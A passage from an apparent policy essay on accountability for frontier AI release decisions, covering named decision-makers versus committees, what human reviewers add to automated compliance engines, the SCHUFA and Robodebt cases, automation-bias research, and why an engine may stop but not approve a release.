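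Naming an officer is therefore fair only if she has the power to refuse and the means to use it. The resources that the Code requires for people with risk responsibilities are a reasonable minimum. She also needs enough time to read the evidence and protection from being fired for delaying a launch.

OpenAI's framework avoids the worst version of this problem by giving the decision to the chief executive, who has the power to refuse. But it also lets him designate somebody else, who may lack the authority to delay a product that the chief executive plainly wants. If he delegates, he should remain answerable for his choice of delegate and for any pressure he puts on them.

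A committee may seem fairer than a single officer because its members share the burden of the decision. They also know different things, so one of them may notice a danger that a single officer would miss. But when many people contribute to a decision, it becomes difficult to hold any of them responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands.

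A committee can also become less careful than one person. Suppose that a reviewer who feels solely responsible has a 60% chance of noticing a serious flaw in a release file. Four reviewers who work just as carefully and independently would almost always find it. But if each relies on the others and reads only the summary, the chance for each might fall to 20%:

```
One careful reviewer:                             60%
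Four careful reviewers:           1 − 0.4^4  ≈    97%
Four who rely on one another:     1 − 0.8^4  ≈    59%
```

The last committee is slightly worse than the single reviewer, and each of its members can truthfully say that three colleagues also approved the file. The percentages are invented, and real committees may do much better, but an extra signature doesn't necessarily add a check.

British financial regulation offers a way to reduce both dangers. Since 2016, each senior manager of a bank has had a written statement of her responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can take action against her personally, but only if it shows that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. She can't shift responsibility to a committee, because the statement identifies her area. She also has a defence if her colleagues concealed the problem or refused her the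 means to fix it.

AI companies could adopt a similar division without waiting for a law. A committee would advise, one person with the power to refuse would decide, and the board would review the decision. For an invented release, the record might read:

```
Advice:      advisory group, 5 to 2 for another month of testing
Decision:    chief executive, release now
Reason:      the feature that needs testing is switched off at launch
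Review:      board committee examined the reason and did not reverse
```

All members of the advisory group, including the two who disagreed, answer for the quality of their advice. The chief executive answers for departing from it, and the board committee answers for letting his decision stand. If an engineer had hidden a bad test result, the engineer would answer for that, and the others would have to explain only why they hadn't found it. The chief executive remains fully responsible for the decision even though others shared the work.

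The scapegoat objection is therefore a reason for companies to choose the right person and support her properly, but not a good reason to leave the post empty. The committee objection is harder to answer with better procedures alone, because a group decision can always leave an outsider unsure whose reasons prevailed. It is better for one named person with real authority to decide on a release, provided that the advice she received is kept on record.

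Advisers who know what the chief executive wants may distort that record by softening their recommendation to match his decision. They should therefore send the recommendation to the board committee at the same time as they send it to him.

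## What human review must add, and when it adds nothing

An executive with full power to refuse a release may still sign without reading the file. A rule engine's "all tests passed" makes this tempting because the work looks already done. What the executive and her reviewers must add depends on what the engine left undone.

### Six tasks for a reviewer

Suppose a company wants to let its model change settings on customers' computers, and its engine has passed the release file. The file includes results from outside testers who attacked the model. A reviewer who verifies the facts calls the testers and learns that they received a version from two months earlier, which couldn't change any settings. Confirming only that the file contains a score and that the link to the report works would look like verification, but it would repeat checks the engine had already made.

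Somebody also has to choose an interpretation of each open-textured duty and record it. A useful note might read: "We take 'state of the art' to include attacks by other AI agents, because three competitors now test for them. Moreau, 4 March, to be reconsidered in September." An official can disagree with that note, but she can't do much with "Legal confirms that our testing is state of the art", because the lawyers haven't said what they took "state of the art" to mean.

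No rule covers a danger that nobody has thought of, so a reviewer must spend some time looking without a checklist. After two days of reading random conversations, she might notice that hundreds of small water companies have asked the model how to set up the same pump controller, and that it gave them all the same insecure configuration. Tests for misuse wouldn't reveal this, because nobody misused the model, yet one attacker could now break into all of these companies. Many forms reduce this task to a box marked "other risks", where reviewers enter "none" after reading only the summary.

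A reviewer can find out whether two risks multiply by asking the hacking team and the manipulation team to plan one attack together. If a committee hears the two teams separately, approves both results and then declares the overall risk acceptable, it has not considered how the risks combine.

A reviewer should give reasons specific enough that someone could prove them wrong. "Testers got past the filter in 3 of 200 attempts, and each success took an expert more than 40 hours" is specific enough, because another expert might get past the filter in an afternoon. "We carefully considered all relevant factors" is too vague to refute.

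Human review adds nothing if the reviewer can't refuse a release, as when her form offers only "approve" and "approve with comments". She has the power to refuse if the release waits until she agrees or until the chief executive overrules her in writing.

Software can help with most of these tasks. A program can compare the tested version with the one about to go on sale, and a language model can suggest dangers the reviewers overlooked or raise objections to the reasons they gave. Companies should use such help, but a person still has to judge whether a suggested danger is real and whether a reason holds up against the objections.

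### The legal test of human involvement

Courts have had to decide when a person's part in an automated decision is too small to count. The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, from the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU). According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), it was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

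A lender had turned down a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whether to enter into contracts.

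If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, nobody would have owed OQ, the loan applicant, a full explanation, because SCHUFA had only produced a score and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

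The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never complains. A company may make such decisions by software alone only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

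This test concerns how much influence the output has, so putting an employee at the end of the process doesn't necessarily satisfy it. But the Court set no maximum rate of agreement and didn't describe what a bank clerk would have to do for her involvement to count. The agreement rate alone would be a poor measure of review. If an engine is right in 980 of 1,000 cases, a careful reviewer will agree with it about 980 times, and someone who never opens a file will agree 1,000 times. The two differ only in the 20 cases the engine gets wrong.

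In April 2023, a few months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough.

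Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of cases in which companies may use solely automated decisions. This would have let a company rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by a network of digital-rights groups, said this would weaken the article and reported that the member states' first compromise draft no longer contained the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The Society for Computers & Law's summary of that position, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, mentions no change to Article 22. Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only once it has its own position, which *Mehr KI-Training, weniger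 Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) expects in February. The existing article applies until the two agree on a final text.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. For remote biometric identification, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

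Reviewers who know about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, can still be affected by it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of this bias but doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of it. A provider can display a warning, but the company using the system decides whether its staff have six minutes or an hour for each case.

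Neither article directly governs the release of a frontier model. Article 22 protects a person from certain decisions about her, and a release isn't a decision about anyone in particular. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models as such. If an attacker might use a model to reach a hospital, its patients can't use either article to demand that a human consider the release. A company can still voluntarily ask the question behind SCHUFA by checking whether its executive has ever reached a different conclusion from the engine, and why.

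### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known case of an automated rule without a sound legal basis. The government began it as a pilot in 2015, using software to claim back welfare benefits. The software compared the annual income in tax records with the income that people had reported every fortnight to Centrelink, the welfare agency. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply evidence to explain the difference, the software spread the annual income evenly over the period of employment, often a whole year, and calculated a debt from the average.

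Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing:

```
Actual income while on benefits:     A$0 per fortnight
Income in the tax records:           13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000
Averaged income:                     A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 per fortnight
```

For simplicity, this example assumes that her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 a fortnight. The software calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, and it claims A$5,200 that she doesn't owe. The division by 26 is correct, but the law based benefits on a person's income in each fortnight, so an average couldn't prove a debt for someone whose income varied.

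Before the scheme, compliance officers investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for records. The government removed most of this work and left it to recipients to disprove the debt, in some cases with payslips several years old. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement and put the debts unlawfully claimed from some 433,000 people at about A$1.76 billion. The government had already collected about A$750 million of this. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

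In 2014, government lawyers advised that the proposed averaging was inconsistent with social security law, but the proposal that reached the cabinet the next year didn't mention this. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average alone didn't prove a debt. The government neither appealed against his rulings nor stopped the scheme. It conceded the point in November 2019, after a recipient, Deanna Amato, challenged her debt in the Federal Court.

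A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report. It found that officials had failed to act on the legal problem and in some cases concealed it. The commission heard from families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Its 57 recommendations included a legal framework for automated government decisions, a clear way for people to seek review, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them.

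In Robodebt, having a person check each calculation would have changed little, because the calculations were right. An officer who verified the facts by asking the employer for payslips would have caught many of the false debts. The 2014 lawyers and Carney did the harder work of interpreting the law, but none of them could stop the scheme. Robodebt is therefore strong evidence that reviewers who interpret the law also need the power to act on their conclusions. It is a limited guide to frontier models, because its victims at least received a letter they could contest, while people exposed to the risk from a new model usually receive nothing.

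### The evidence against human review

Laws often treat a human reviewer as a safeguard without evidence that people can do the job. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, and fourteen emphasise human discretion. Only seven require "meaningful" involvement, and none defines it precisely. Together, these seven suggest that a reviewer must have the competence and authority to override the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all relevant information instead of depending on its output.

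Green doubts that even this would help much. Reviewers in many high-stakes settings can already override the software, but they often do it badly. American judges have frequently rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. There are exceptions, such as one American county where staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

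Later experiments mostly support his doubts. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were just as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. In interviews, they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

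Training doesn't reliably stop people from following bad AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73% on average for its diagnoses, against 85% for the other group, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice, and the study had no group working without AI that could separate the two effects.

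In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) compared people's accuracy with and without an AI assistant. They gave 1,372 people puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong, and secretly controlled whether the assistant answered correctly. In the first of three experiments, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Paying participants for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved their performance, but wrong answers from the assistant still lowered accuracy.

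The effort of objecting matters too. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 participants check an AI system's suggestions. Those who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. Participants who were sceptical of AI found more errors. A company that lets a reviewer approve with one click but asks for a two-page memo to refuse is probably encouraging approval, even if it tells her she is independent.

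These studies used short tasks with known answers. A team that spends two weeks on a release file may do better than someone solving puzzles online, though it will face commercial pressure that the experiments lacked. None of the studies tested people who decide whether to release frontier models, so they don't provide an error rate for that work. But given their results, a company that counts human review among its safeguards should have to show that the review works.

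Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But the combination tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI alone was better. A person who rechecks an engine's count of training compute will probably add little except new mistakes. She can add more by calling the testers or questioning an interpretation, which the engine can't do.

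Green concludes that weak oversight is harmful if it makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets its vendor blame the reviewer. He would keep people involved, but require a government agency to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and obtain public approval before using the algorithm. An AI company could adopt the second requirement by measuring how many planted faults its reviewers find before it relies on them in a safety report.

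### How to make review more independent

A common proposal is that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to give a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The method makes people more independent but not necessarily more accurate. It is most useful where a disagreement leads to further work, such as a third person examining the case.

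Human review also fails if reviewers see only flagged cases, since they know before they begin that the engine flagged each one. A company can mix in some unflagged cases and remove the labels. Reviewers then have to judge each case on its merits, and the company can check what the engine let through.

Rotating reviewers reduces the effects of fatigue and familiarity. Attention declines during monotonous work, which is why EU aviation rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing. Over a longer period, a reviewer who works with the same product team every week may start to trust its files because she likes the people. A newcomer doesn't have that loyalty, but also doesn't know the files well enough to notice that a usual test is missing. Replacing half of a review team at a time brings in reviewers without those ties while keeping some who know the files.

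The most informative remedy is to plant errors for reviewers to find. Airport security software inserts images of fictional weapons into scans of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. The inserted images also make targets less rare, which helps because people often miss rare things. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did.

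An AI company could test its reviewers by planting 20 errors in release files over a few months, such as a test report for the wrong version. If the reviewers found 12, their estimated detection rate would be 60%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 81%. Even this rough estimate is much better evidence of the review's quality than a policy document that calls it "rigorous". The company would need to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before anyone acts on the files. The method can't measure how well reviewers spot dangers that nobody has imagined, because nobody can plant those.

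### Flags, misses and minutes

How much reviewers can achieve also depends on what the engine sends them. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes to its AI products, of which 20 breach the law. Its engine catches 95% of the breaches and wrongly flags 10% of the other changes:

```
                     Flagged    Not flagged    Total
Breaches                19            1           20
Lawful changes          98          882          980
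Total                  117          883        1,000
```

Only 19 of the 117 flags, or 16%, are real. Because about five in six are false alarms, a reviewer may start to dismiss flags quickly. If she correctly recognises 80% of the real ones, the process still catches about 15 of the original 20 breaches, or 76%, down from the 95% that the engine flagged. Her work is still useful because it lets 98 lawful changes go ahead, but in this example it makes the process more permissive rather than safer.

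The twentieth breach is among the 883 unflagged changes, which nobody reviews. A random sample of 100 of these has only an 11% chance of including it. Sampling is more useful for checking whether the engine catches as many breaches as the company thinks. If it caught half of them instead of 95%, ten would be among the unflagged changes, and the same sample would have about a 70% chance of including at least one. The company can't learn this from the flagged changes, however carefully it reviews them.

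A reviewer also needs enough time. Suppose the engine raises 400 flags a week and a proper review takes 20 minutes:

```
Time needed:        400 × 20 minutes = 8,000 minutes ≈ 133 hours
Time available:     1 reviewer × 40 hours = 2,400 minutes
Time per flag:      2,400 / 400 = 6 minutes
```

The company needs at least four reviewers, and more to cover meetings and holidays. A single reviewer can either review 120 flags properly and leave 280 waiting, or spend six minutes on each flag, which is less than a third of the time she needs. The second option produces tidier statistics because every case has a signature. At Robodebt's peak of 20,000 cases a week, even 20 minutes per case would have occupied about 167 full-time officers. That helps explain why the government wanted to remove the checks and why restoring them would have been expensive.

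A company can relieve some of this pressure by reviewing different actions in different ways. Paul and Nandy propose that software should pause for approval before an irreversible action. It can take a reversible action of moderate risk immediately and queue it for later review, while people check a sample of the rest. Their framework also compares the length of the queue with the reviewers' capacity. Their chatbot audit included 14 hours of human review, which suggests that a company should budget for such work before it installs an engine.

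Raising the engine's threshold would also shorten the queue, but the engine would then miss more breaches. A company that raises it because its reviewers are busy is accepting more risk to save on staffing, so the change should require approval from the person accountable for that risk.

### Why an engine may stop but not release

An engine can safely have more power to stop a change than to permit one. A product team whose change is wrongly stopped will complain the same day, and a person can correct the mistake. If the engine wrongly permits a dangerous change, the first sign may be harm to someone outside the company. Some changes, such as publishing a model's weights, also can't be undone once permitted and made.

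A stop is also easier to justify than a permission because, as with a "fail", one unmet condition is enough. A release, unlike most pauses, may expose outsiders to danger, so a person has to be accountable for it.

Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) discusses AI agents designed to refuse illegal orders. Such an agent could block an unlawful act without having any authority to approve a lawful one. The proceedings compare this with the ways states already try to prevent abuses by their own officials, including several independent veto points. They also list "perfect enforcement" among the risks participants discussed. An engine that blocked every technical breach, however harmless, would remove the discretion that people normally use to make rules tolerable.

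An engine that stops work automatically will sometimes do so on a false alarm. In the example above, it would halt 98 lawful changes to catch 19 breaches. If each needless halt costs 5,000 euros in delay, the total is 490,000 euros, or about 26,000 euros for each breach caught. That expense is worthwhile if the breaches could help someone attack a hospital, but not if most of them are missing file names. A company should therefore let an engine stop work only for conditions that matter, and have it send reminders for the others.

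Frequent false alarms also cause harm that is less visible. Engineers learn to split a large change into small ones that stay below the limit, and managers press for a looser rule. Each stop should therefore go to a person who can lift it quickly. Since reviewers often override software for bad reasons, that person should write down the reason for lifting it, and a colleague should read some of these explanations every month.

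Blocking an action can be more dangerous than allowing it. An engine that blocks a security update because a form is incomplete leaves customers exposed. One that holds back an incident report because a field is empty may make the company miss a deadline, even though the Code of Practice allows gaps in a first report. Before a company gives an engine the power to block an action, it should check that blocking it is safer.

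The work then divides as follows:

| Who acts | Work | What a person contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The engine, automatically | Adding up compute, tracking deadlines, starting tests, storing results, drawing random samples, and passing routine updates within limits that the board has already accepted | Checks samples and answers for the rules |
| The engine may stop, but only a person may release | Scores above a limit, missing evaluations, tools that nobody has tested, and more flags than the reviewers have time for | Finds the cause, then lifts the stop with a written reason or keeps it in place |
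| A person must decide | Whether the facts are true, what an open-textured duty requires, whether an unlisted danger matters, whether the overall risk is acceptable, and whether to release a new model | Gives reasons that others can contest, and can refuse |

A company can move some work from the second row to the first as it gathers evidence. Suppose an engine stops every change to a chatbot's wording, and reviewers carefully examine 200 of these stops and find no breach. By a standard statistical rule, the true share of breaches is probably below 3 in 200, or 1.5%. Whether that is low enough depends on how much harm a breach could do, so a person has to approve the move. Work in the third row can't move this way, because a long record of good releases doesn't show who should bear the risk of the next one.
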